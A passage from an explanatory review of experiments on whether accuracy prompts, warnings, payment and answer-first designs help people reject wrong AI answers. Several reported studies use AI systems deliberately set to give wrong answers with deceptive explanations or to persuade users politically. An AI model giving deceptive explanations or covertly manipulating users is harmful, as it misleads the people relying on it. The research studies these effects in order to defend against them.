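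| Answer-first | Commit to a judgment, see the AI's verdict and explanation, then keep or revise it |
| Logic check | See the AI's verdict and explanation, say whether the reasons are true and would prove the verdict, then judge |

In the four groups with AI, each person would see honest explanations for correct verdicts and deceptive explanations for wrong ones. Every headline would appear with its honest explanation for some people and its deceptive one for others, so that an unusual headline couldn't produce the result. A smaller set of ordinary chatbot errors would test whether the findings also apply to unintentional mistakes. Some of the deceptive explanations should be logically valid and others invalid, since a logic check may help only against the invalid ones.

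Researchers would record which of the AI's verdicts people accepted, how long they took and how satisfied they were. The no-prompt group could answer a neutral question of similar length, to test whether an accuracy prompt works merely by slowing people down. Participants should not learn the right answers until the end, because chatbot users rarely get such feedback. To keep the error rate realistic, each person could see mostly correct verdicts, but the study would then need more people to collect enough responses to wrong ones.

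The main result would be whether an intervention reduces acceptance of deceptive explanations more than acceptance of honest ones. Detecting such a difference takes a lot of data. Suppose an intervention cuts acceptance of deceptive explanations from 50% to 40% and leaves acceptance of honest ones at 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly 700 judgments of each kind of explanation in each group, and more in practice because judgments by the same person tend to resemble each other.

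### Trials that come close

No published trial seems to have used this whole design, though several have used parts of it. Danry and colleagues compared honest and deceptive explanations and measured belief, but tested no intervention. Bo and colleagues compared interventions using both good and bad advice and found mixed results, but all their participants answered before seeing the advice, and none worked entirely without AI.

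The AI Watchdog trial measured behaviour and compared a dismissable warning with one that required a written reply. People who had to reply went along with 63.0% of the manipulative suggestions, which was not significantly different from the rate with the dismissable warning or with no warning. With 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. All the groups used the same manipulative chatbot. Participants also made some choices after ordinary, helpful messages, but the compliance rate excludes those choices, so it can't show whether the warnings put people off good suggestions too.

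The largest of these trials, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), tested a warning that people read before talking to a chatbot. Some of the 3,208 American participants read that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Participants then discussed a political issue with a model that was trying to change their mind. The warning reduced the change in their attitudes by about 48%. It didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that it protected people without making them suspicious of AI in general.

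Reported trust is weak evidence of whether people accept what AI tells them, because they may keep a good opinion of AI and still discount its answers. The model's arguments were also about political attitudes, where there is often no correct answer. Orchinik and Rand call for research into whether such warnings can make people more discerning rather than more sceptical. A fairly cheap way to start would be to add a group that talks to an honest chatbot about questions of fact.

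## Accuracy prompts in research on false news

Most tests of accuracy prompts involve people deciding what to share on social media. These experiments usually include both true and false headlines and measure discernment, which here means how much more willing people are to share true headlines than false ones.

### Why people share headlines they could recognise as false

Pennycook and Rand express their inattention account as a small mathematical model. The value that a person expects from sharing a post x is

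U(x) = −a₁β_F F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + a_kβ_kC_k(x)

F(x) is how false the post is, and each C(x) is some other characteristic, such as how funny it is or how well it fits the person's politics. Each β is a preference, or how much the person cares about that characteristic. Each a stands for attention and is either 1 or 0. Only a few can be 1 at once, because attention is limited. The higher U is, the more likely the person is to share the post.

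Suppose someone dislikes sharing falsehoods with a strength of 3, likes posts that fit their politics with a strength of 2 and likes funny posts with a strength of 1 (these numbers are invented). They can attend to two characteristics at a time. While they are thinking about politics and humour, a false post that is funny and fits their politics is worth 2 + 1 = 3 to them. If a prompt makes them think about accuracy instead of humour, the post's value drops to 2 − 3 = −1, and they probably won't share it. The prompt hasn't changed their preferences. In line with this, Pennycook and Rand report that a prompt had no significant effect on how important people later said it was to share only accurate news.

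If the account is right, people should be better at judging accuracy than at deciding what to share. Epstein, Berinsky and colleagues (2021), in *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online*, tested this with 20 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. People who judged accuracy rated 67.7% of the true headlines and 40.9% of the false ones as accurate. Another group, shown the same headlines, said they would consider sharing 54.1% of the true ones and 48.3% of the false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

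People were thus willing to share more false headlines than they would have called accurate. The gap of about 7 percentage points is a minimum estimate of how often they would share something they could have recognised as false. But they also judged four in ten false headlines to be accurate, and reminding them to think about truth helps little with those.

Inattention is only one possible explanation for why people share false news. Some people share falsehoods knowingly, to provoke others or cause chaos. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, blame the reward system of social media, where attention-grabbing posts earn likes and algorithms then show them to more people, whether or not they are accurate. They argue that meaningfully reducing misinformation requires changing those rewards. Testing accuracy prompts helps separate these explanations, since a reminder should have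 no effect on people who already know that a post is false and don't mind.

### What the prompts look like

Epstein and colleagues compared eight prompts in a survey experiment with 9,070 American social media users. Participants saw either a prompt or no prompt immediately before saying which COVID-19 headlines they would share.

| Prompt | What participants saw | Effect on sharing discernment |
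|---|---|---|
| Single rating | One headline on an unrelated topic, to rate for accuracy | Up by about 50% |
| Importance question | A question about how important it was to them to share only accurate news | Up by about 50% |
| Tips | Four short tips on digital literacy, from a set that Facebook developed | Up by about 50% |
| Series of ratings | Several unrelated headlines to rate, with feedback after each | Up by about 100% |
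| Social norms (two versions) | A statement that most people think accuracy is important | No significant change |

The other two prompts added a norms message to the tips or to the importance question, and both worked. A 50% increase was about 3 percentage points, and a 100% increase was about 6. Pennycook and Rand have also used a 30-second video, in the style of a public service announcement, that reminds people to think about accuracy before sharing.

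The tips contained advice, yet they worked no better than rating the accuracy of a single headline. Epstein and colleagues conclude that the prompts work almost entirely by directing attention rather than by teaching. But the question has to be about accuracy. Asking people how funny or entertaining headlines were did not change what they shared afterwards.

The prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that people perceived as least accurate (the correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the change in sharing was 0.74). This supports the view that paying attention to accuracy helps only when people can tell that an item is false, and misleading explanations make it harder to tell.

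### Twenty experiments from one research group

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 experiments with 26,863 American participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, the prompts lowered willingness to share false headlines by 3.4 points from a baseline of 34.1, a relative fall of 10%. Willingness to share true headlines rose by 0.6 points, which was not significant. This suggests that prompts don't put people off sharing true news.

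The same analysis gives a 72% increase in discernment. That figure sounds much larger than the 10% because participants without a prompt were only slightly more willing to share true headlines than false ones. The gap was 5.3 points, and the prompts added 3.8. Even after a prompt, average willingness to share was about 31 for false headlines and 40 for true ones.

All 20 experiments came from Pennycook and Rand's own group. This let them include every experiment they had run between 2017 and 2020 that met their criteria, including 11 they had not published, and analyse them all in the same way. Journals' preference for positive results therefore can't have inflated the estimate. But a group's habits in choosing headlines and designing surveys can affect all its experiments, and pooling them doesn't remove that influence.

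In their review, Pennycook and Rand suggest that independent replications add less here than in laboratory research, because the experiments all run online. This isn't very convincing, since another team may recruit from a different pool of participants and may use the data to examine questions that the first team did not.

### The replication dispute

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the second experiment from *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*. In the original, people who first rated one unrelated headline showed nearly three times as much discernment as people who had not. The replication used 30 headlines, most of them from the original study, and recruited participants through a different supplier.

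The first 701 participants showed no significant effect (p = 0.67), although a sample of that size had a 90% chance of detecting an effect three quarters as large as the original. The replication plan then required more data, and after another 882 people took part, the combined sample showed a significant effect (p = 0.017) about half the size of the original. On a scale from 1 to 6, average willingness to share false headlines was 2.89 with the prompt and 3.04 without it. Testing the data twice increases the risk of a false positive, and the p-value doesn't correct for this.

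Roozenbeek and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the original study. The original researchers had predicted that the prompt would make people less willing to share false headlines, but they found that it made people more willing to share true ones. The published article did not mention the prediction. The replication and the pooled analysis of 20 experiments both found the predicted fall in sharing false headlines, so the prediction was probably right, but a single experiment can evidently be an unreliable guide to a prompt's effects.

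The two teams also disagree about how quickly the effect fades. Roozenbeek and colleagues thought it might be concentrated in the first few headlines after the prompt, though their test for a steady decline fell just short of significance (p = 0.052). Pennycook and Rand answered with data from eight of their experiments (10,236 participants). The prompts raised discernment by 6.5 points on the first four headlines and by 4.5 points after that, a decline that also fell just short of significance (p = 0.062).

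Pennycook and Rand conclude that the effect lasts at least for the length of a survey. Their data and the replication are easy to reconcile, however, if the effect is strongest at the start and then settles at a lower level. Surveys of 20 or 30 headlines can't measure how much of the effect remains the next day. Pennycook and Rand don't expect the effect of a single prompt to last long, because attention shifts easily. They recommend that platforms rotate different prompts so that users don't learn to ignore them. They report that adding the replication to their 20 experiments made no meaningful difference to the overall result.

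Researchers also disagreed about whether the effect depends on political party. Roozenbeek and colleagues found a significant effect among Democrats but not among Republicans, although the difference between the parties was not itself significant. Researchers on both sides then ran a joint study, known as an adversarial collaboration. The resulting paper, *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel and colleagues, 2024), pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and analysed them in many different ways.

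Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 of the researchers' statistical models. Rating a single headline helped Democrats more than Republicans, but for prompts in general, whether one side benefited more depended on choices such as how the researchers measured political leaning and whom they excluded. Half of the analyses showed a significant difference between the two sides. Someone choosing a prompt for a politically mixed audience can expect it to help both sides somewhat, but can be less sure that it will help them equally.

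### Tests on Facebook and Twitter

Survey participants may not actually share what they say they would. In an early field test that Pennycook and Rand describe in their review, automated Twitter accounts followed people who had shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars, two highly partisan right-wing sites. The researchers sent those who followed back a private message asking them to judge the accuracy of a neutral headline. Very few replied, but in the next 24 hours the recipients shared news from more trustworthy sources.

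*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) tested accuracy prompts in the form of advertisements, which platforms can deliver to far more people. A team at Meta randomly assigned 33 million American Facebook users to see accuracy ads or ordinary ones. The accuracy ads included tips for thinking critically, a nine-second video and a poll about the importance of accuracy.

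Among users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the first ad reduced the number who shared any in the next hour by 2.6% in relative terms. The ads had no detectable effect on the other 93.5% of users. They also had no detectable effect over the full three weeks, during which people in the accuracy group saw an average of only 3.2 accuracy ads.

Lin and colleagues ran three experiments on Twitter with 75,763 active users who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites or other questionable content. They showed people about three ads a day for at least eight days, using 50 different videos to keep people from ignoring them. Users assigned to the ads shared 3.7% less of this content than the comparison group. Only about 60% of those assigned received an ad, and the researchers estimate a 6.3% reduction for that group. The effect did not fade during the campaign, which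 suggests that frequent and varied prompts can keep working for at least about a week.

A fourth Twitter experiment, with 81,290 people who had not recently shared low-quality news, found no significant effect. The pooled effect across all four experiments was not significant either. Lin and colleagues had expected prompts to help only people who would otherwise share misinformation, and they recommend aiming the ads at that group.

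The number of other posts did not fall significantly on either platform, so the ads probably didn't just make people share less of everything. On Twitter, though, the proportion of posts linking to low-quality sites did not change significantly, so the evidence for better discernment is weaker there.

The effects on real platforms are smaller than those in surveys, partly because people can scroll past an advertisement. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, a 2025 report on two field studies of an educational video on Twitter, estimates that about a quarter of the people who received the video watched it. A prompt that users can't scroll past might have a larger effect, but it would also interrupt them more.

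### How prompts compare with other interventions

The survey results extend beyond the United States. In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, each participant saw 10 true and 10 false headlines about COVID-19. According to Lin and colleagues, an accuracy prompt reduced the sharing of false claims by 9.4% in this study of more than 34,000 people, close to the 10% reduction in the American experiments.

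Prompts that target something other than accuracy can also work. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) describes an experiment with false posts that made many participants angry. Existing nudges reduced sharing, but nudges that used distraction to manage the anger reduced it more. *User Interface Designs to Address Cancer Misinformation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people who saw prompts were less willing to "like" false posts about cancer and more willing to flag them ("somewhat to moderately" willing, compared with "slightly" willing without a prompt).

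The largest comparison, *Combating misinformation*, tested nine prominent interventions on 33,233 Americans in the same setting. Many improved discernment, even though they work through different psychological mechanisms. It is therefore risky to infer from one prompt's success that inattention is the main reason people share false news.

### Sharing less without believing less

Most of these experiments measured willingness to share, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually wants to know what to believe. A prompt can reduce sharing without changing belief. Under the inattention account, people can already recognise false news, so there is little reason to expect a prompt to change what they believe.

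Research on belief is less encouraging for prompts used alone. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) combined prompts with psychological inoculation, which teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary of the five experiments, a video about emotional language helped people spot emotional manipulation but not tell true headlines from false ones; people who received an accuracy prompt before the video got better at telling them apart.

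The prompt probably had no effect on its own because people rating a headline's accuracy are already thinking about accuracy. Combined with the video, it may have helped by making them apply the lesson about emotion when judging whether a headline was true.

Asking about the truth of a specific claim can have a longer-lasting effect on belief. *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) examined people's tendency to believe statements more when they have seen them before. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. This happens even with claims they know enough to reject, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard".

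In each of four experiments, participants first rated a set of statements either for how interesting they were or for how true they were. Later they rated the truth of the same statements mixed with new ones. In the fourth experiment, 89 students gave their second ratings two days after the first, and then took a test that showed which of the relevant facts they knew. The table gives their average second ratings of false statements, from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"):

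| First task | Student knew the fact: repeated statement | Student knew the fact: new statement | Student didn't know: repeated statement | Student didn't know: new statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | 2.87 | 2.67 | 4.10 | 3.96 |
| Rate truth | 2.52 | 2.61 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Rating truth at first exposure removed the effect of repetition on belief only when students knew the relevant fact. Otherwise, repetition raised belief just as it did after ratings of interest, and both groups leaned towards believing the falsehoods, with average ratings around 4. Judging truth took little extra time in the first experiment, at 5.6 seconds per statement compared with 4.1 for judging interest.

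In this procedure, participants judged every claim that would later reappear, whereas a typical accuracy prompt asks about one unrelated headline and relies on people to keep thinking about accuracy when they read the next. The experiments also measured the extra belief that comes from repetition, which is smaller than the total effect of a persuasive argument. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, found a similar benefit with news headlines in two experiments with 575 people.

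Giving people a reason to care about accuracy may not be enough. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) reports on later experiments in which Brashier and colleagues offered participants a $1 bonus. The bonus did not change the effect of repetition, even when the researchers kept reminding participants about it. Having to judge each statement probably works better than a general wish to be right because it makes people compare the claim with what they remember.

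## Reminding users about accuracy when an AI answers

Researchers developed accuracy prompts for people scrolling through news and deciding what to share. A designer could put a similar prompt, such as "How accurate do you think this is?", beside a chatbot's answer. Whether it would help there depends on why people accept misleading explanations.

### Why a reminder might not carry over

In the news experiments, accuracy prompts seemed to work by narrowing the gap between what people believed and what they were willing to share. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a headline is true has no such gap. They are already thinking about accuracy. So were the people who rated headlines, and prompts alone didn't help them.

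The AI's explanation is another obstacle to accuracy prompts. A reader who stops to think about the Abort-a-Palooza headline will look for reasons to believe or doubt it, and the AI has just mentioned a bus tour, a campaign name and a city. Reading the explanation more carefully could even make the headline more convincing.

AI explanations can mislead people even when they have a reason to be accurate. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether eight AI answers were correct, half of which were wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment. They still accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards.

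### Why it might carry over

People who want the truth don't always check what they are told. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed real chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to make available. They used a language model to classify users' replies to 368,644 answers that contained something checkable. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of cases. In the rest, they carried on without visibly questioning it.

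Some of those users may have checked elsewhere, and many of the answers were presumably right. But the figure also includes users who only asked the chatbot something like "Are you sure?", which gets them another answer from the same source.

People also accept wrong answers they could have recognised as wrong. In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult GPT-4o on the same page. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the model to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. It gave a short rationale with each answer, so the wrong answers came with deceptive explanations.

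People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the AI got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on only about half of the puzzles, but when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

Participants could reject those answers without outside facts, because each puzzle contained all the information needed to solve it. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% suggests that about 14 in every 100 answers were wrong but would have been right without the AI. A reminder might recover some of these if it got people to work through the puzzle themselves. It would help much less if users could not check the answer by reasoning.

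### Warnings that the AI may be wrong

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of an accuracy prompt against deceptive AI explanations. The closest experiments mostly test disclaimers, which warn users that the AI can make mistakes. A disclaimer could work by making people suspicious of the AI even if they pay no more attention to the answer, whereas an accuracy prompt only asks about the claim.

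The usual one-line warning may have very little effect. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu tested the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" with medical students. The students took the chatbot's diagnostic advice about as readily with the warning as without it.

A more specific warning may work somewhat better. For the master's thesis *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) had 70 people judge 25 short news items before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. Some versions of the system also highlighted the words that had most influenced its verdict, and one of these included a warning that the model might fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events.

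When the AI gave only a verdict and was wrong, about 61% of people's final judgments agreed with it. Agreement was lower with the specific warning, but people may also have followed correct advice less often. The statistical evidence for both differences was weak, partly because each version produced only 140 judgments of wrong advice. The experiment used highlighted words, not arguments, so it can't show whether the warning would work against a persuasive explanation.

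### A reminder to verify

Bo and colleagues ran a larger test, in which they randomly assigned 400 people to see GPT-4o's advice in one of four forms:

- **Control.** The advice named an answer and gave an explanation.
- **Disclaimer.** The same advice ended with "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", and added that the AI might not know the full context.
- **Uncertainty highlighting.** Red or pink marked words that the model had been unsure about when it generated them. Red meant that the model had given the word a probability below about 37%, and pink a probability between about 37% and 61%.
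- **Implied answer.** The advice supported an answer without stating it, so participants had to work out which option it favoured or do the last step of a calculation.

Each person answered two difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They also estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. People answered before and after seeing advice, which could be good or bad, and could earn a small bonus for accurate answers both times.

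The table uses the measures from the section on measurement. A higher ratio means that people were more selective about which advice they followed. For the jars, the table gives results for three definitions of reliance. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group.

| Task and definition of reliance | Measure | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
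| LSAT: switched to the AI's option | Good advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| | Bad advice resisted | 44% | 56% | 62%* | 63%* |
| | Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Jars: moved at all towards the AI's number | Good advice followed | 91% | 91% | 93% | 67%* |
| | Bad advice resisted | 15% | 22% | 23% | 43%* |
| | Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
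| Jars: moved more than halfway | Good advice followed | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| | Bad advice resisted | 39% | 47% | 42% | 55%* |
| | Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Jars: moved almost all the way | Good advice followed | 47% | 39% | 30%* | 34% |
| | Bad advice resisted | 68% | 79%* | 77% | 67% |
| | Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.45 | 1.91 | 1.34 | 1.03 |

The disclaimer significantly improved the ratio on the LSAT questions (p = 0.04) but not on the jars. On the LSAT, people resisted more bad advice without rejecting more good advice. Their ability to tell good advice from bad, measured by d′ in signal detection theory, rose from about 0.26 to 0.70, while their general willingness to follow advice hardly changed. Highlighting and the implied answer also led people to resist more bad advice on the LSAT, but people seemed to follow less of the good advice too.

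A reminder to verify may have worked better on the LSAT because each question contains all the information needed to answer it, so participants could check the AI's reasoning against the text. In the jar photographs, many of the beans were hidden. Bo and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the advice about the jars was longer and more detailed, which may have led some people to accept it as a shortcut and others to ignore it.

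The LSAT result could also be a fluke. The table contains 12 comparisons of ratios with the control group, and only this one was significant. If none of the interventions had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46%. The comparisons overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide. The experiment also used just two LSAT questions, and no group's final accuracy differed significantly from the control group's.

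The implied answer took the most effort and brought no clear gain in judgment. In the jar task, the ratio of time spent on the second answer to time spent on the first was nearly double the control group's. If following advice means moving more than halfway toward it, people followed good and bad advice equally often, at 45%. (The paper gives p = 0.17 for the fall in good advice followed from 80% to 45%, which is probably a misprint because the smaller fall from 91% to 67% has p < 0.001.) Bo and colleagues suspect that some people didn't think the calculation was worth doing.

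Highlighting also took people significantly longer, while the disclaimer added little time. Participants in all three groups rated the advice as less helpful than the control group did.

Bo and colleagues also found that, across all groups, people's confidence in their LSAT answers rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the AI than after a right one. The disclaimer helped somewhat. Among people who saw it and followed the AI, confidence rose less when the advice was bad.

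All four groups answered first, so these results show what a disclaimer adds when users already have an answer. Users without their own answer would have nothing to compare with the AI's advice, and the reminder might have less effect. The researchers also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so participants could "verify" only by thinking again. This makes the disclaimer more like an accuracy prompt than its wording suggests.

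### Paying people to be right

A reminder appeals to users' existing wish to be accurate. Paying them adds another reason, so it is in most respects a stronger test of whether a lack of motivation is the problem.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined payment with feedback. About half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The others received neither. Everyone could consult the AI on every puzzle except one, which Shaw and Nave placed at random to see how people did alone.

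| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed the AI if consulted, when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the AI if consulted, when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |

People followed more of the AI's correct answers and far fewer of its wrong ones. Their d′, which measures how selectively they followed the AI, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. But when they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they still followed it more than half the time.

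Much of the improvement also had little to do with the AI, because people got better at the puzzles in general. When the AI was wrong, people with payment and feedback did about 19 percentage points worse than they did alone, compared with about 12 points worse for the others. This difference could be chance, since each person solved only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from a wrong AI answer.

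The same people received both payment and feedback, so the experiment can't show how much payment alone would have achieved. Feedback may have been responsible for much of the change. In the adviser experiments by Jones and colleagues, people became more careful with a bad adviser only when they learned whether its answers were right. Someone who is told they got a puzzle wrong after following the AI's advice learns that the advice was wrong, which a reminder about accuracy would not reveal.

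*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested payment without feedback. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose a model and questions for which the AI's answers were almost always wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

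Participants in the first two experiments were not paid for accuracy. Without AI, people declined to answer 36% of the questions in one and 44% in the other. When they could ask the AI, these figures fell to 6% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. Participants could choose whether to ask the AI in Studies 2 and 3, but its answer appeared automatically in Study 4.

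| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: payment rule stated once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3: rule repeated with every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4: rule repeated, AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
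| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment improved accuracy among people with AI in all three studies, probably in part because they asked for its advice less often. In Study 2, paid participants asked on 4.93 of the six questions and unpaid participants on 5.44. Accuracy also rose in Study 4, where people couldn't avoid seeing the AI's answer, so some must have read it and rejected it. Even so, paid participants with AI did worse than unpaid participants without it.

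Payment had less effect on whether people admitted that they didn't know, partly because the payment rule let them expect a gain from answering whenever they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 2, paid participants rated their confidence at an average of 73.5 out of 100 with AI and 37.7 without it. Someone who is about 74% sure of an answer expects to gain nearly five cents by giving it. The payment therefore encouraged caution only in people who already doubted the answer.

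These experiments can't show whether payment would also have led people to reject good advice, because the AI gave almost none. The researchers also told the model to answer briefly, so participants mostly saw short wrong answers without the detailed reasons that make a deceptive explanation persuasive.

### What payment can show about a reminder

Payment improved people's answers modestly, so at least some of the errors came from a lack of effort, and a reminder about accuracy could also help. But a reminder gives people no new reason to make an effort, so it is unlikely to do much better than payment.

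A reminder could still help more than payment does. In Brashier and colleagues' work on repeated statements, a bonus for accuracy made no difference, but judging the truth of each statement did help. A prompt can ask about a specific claim as someone reads it, whereas a bonus only gives people more reason to be right. The payments in these experiments were also small, and larger ones might have had more effect.

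Study 3 came close to testing a repeated reminder, because paid participants saw the payment rule beside every question, whereas in Study 2 they saw it only once. Among people with AI, payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers by about six percentage points in Study 3 and by less than one point in Study 2. Repetition may have made people more willing to admit ignorance, but Marcoccia and colleagues had also stopped asking participants how confident they were, which could have changed how often they declined to answer. The gain in correct answers was no larger than in Study 2.

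### From doubting an answer to acting on the result

Even a reminder that makes people doubt an answer may not improve their decisions. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to check it, checking it successfully and relying on it. Someone can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without having found an error. All 18 studies in their review examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. When an intervention fails, it is therefore often unclear whether people never doubted the answer, didn't try to check it or couldn't find the error.

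*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested a message designed to lower people's trust in AI-generated information before they read any. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the message lowered general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated falsehoods on people's reasoning.

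*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in an experiment with 500 people on using AI for health information. One group saw only the standard line that AI can make mistakes. The others first worked through a series of cards describing risks, each with an example of a problematic health conversation. People who saw the cards trusted AI less, rating their trust at 2.73 on a five-point scale compared with 3.13 for the other group. But they were no more confident about deciding when to use AI. Among people who enjoyed effortful thinking less, those who saw the cards were less confident than those who saw only the standard line.

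Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether people followed good or bad advice, so it's unclear whether the lower trust led to better decisions. They also didn't include a group that saw no warning, so they couldn't tell whether the standard line has any effect.

Biswas and Lin studied real conversations in which some chatbot answers included a suggestion to check the evidence or seek confirmation. After these answers, the odds that users would ask for support rather than carry on were 1.23 times as high as after other answers, and the odds that they would dispute the answer were 1.24 times as high. The suggestions may have prompted some of these reactions, but chatbots may also add them to answers that look doubtful anyway.

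Shaw and Nave's puzzles let us roughly separate rejecting a wrong answer from finding the right one. Across their three experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong the other 7.1% of the time. With payment and feedback, the share who rejected the AI's answer and found the right one rose to 37.1%.

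In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. When the AI gave them a wrong answer, 6.2% rejected it and found the right one, while 13.8% rejected it but were still wrong. Some of the 13.8% may have run out of time, which Shaw and Nave counted as a wrong answer. A reminder that makes hurried users suspicious could therefore leave them with a different wrong answer.

Blanchard and colleagues think it is more promising to tell users where an AI tends to fail than to warn them that it sometimes does. They cite Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave people descriptions of an AI system's typical failures. In three tasks, people with these descriptions were better at spotting the AI's errors and at deciding when to rely on it. A designer can write such a description only after finding out where the system fails, which takes more work than adding a general reminder. For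 the Abort-a-Palooza answer, the designer might warn users that the AI invents details about recent events, which would give them a reason to look up the bus tour.

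## Asking users to answer before they see the AI's answer

In an answer-first procedure, users commit to an answer before seeing the AI's and may then revise their own. With reminders and payments, users still see the AI's answer first and then decide whether to believe it.

Versions of this method differ in how much users must do first. In the main experiment by Danry and colleagues, participants only had to move a slider. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence as a percentage before they can see the language model's output.

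### Why the order might matter

The usual argument for answering first is that it prevents anchoring on the AI's answer. Even experts can anchor strongly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Correct suggestions probably helped, which would explain part of the gap, but very experienced radiologists seem unlikely to have misread more than half of the mammograms on their own.

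Answering first should also make disagreement visible. A user who has already called the Abort-a-Palooza headline false knows, on reading the AI's case for it, that either they or the AI must be wrong, while a user who reads the AI's case first may never find out that they would have disagreed. A designer can also use the disagreement, for example by asking the user for a reason or sending the question to a second person.

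The opposing risk is that people defend a wrong first answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, point to several known reasons why people find it hard to reverse a decision: they dislike wasting effort already spent, feel uncomfortable holding conflicting beliefs, and tend to favour evidence for what they already think. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* treats it as an open question whether recording an estimate first reduces harmful reliance or reinforces a wrong estimate.

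Whether it helps to stick to a first answer depends on who is usually right when the user and the AI disagree. Suppose a user is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and the AI on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on 42, with the AI right on 36 and the user right on 6. A procedure that only makes users keep their first answers would then cause far more errors than it prevents.

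If the AI were right only half the time, as in many experiments on misleading explanations, the user and the AI would disagree on 50 questions and the user would be right on 30 of them. Users who stubbornly kept their first answers would then seem to have good judgment. To help with an accurate AI system, the procedure has to make people better at telling when to keep their own answer and when to accept the AI's.

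### An experiment with photographs of meals

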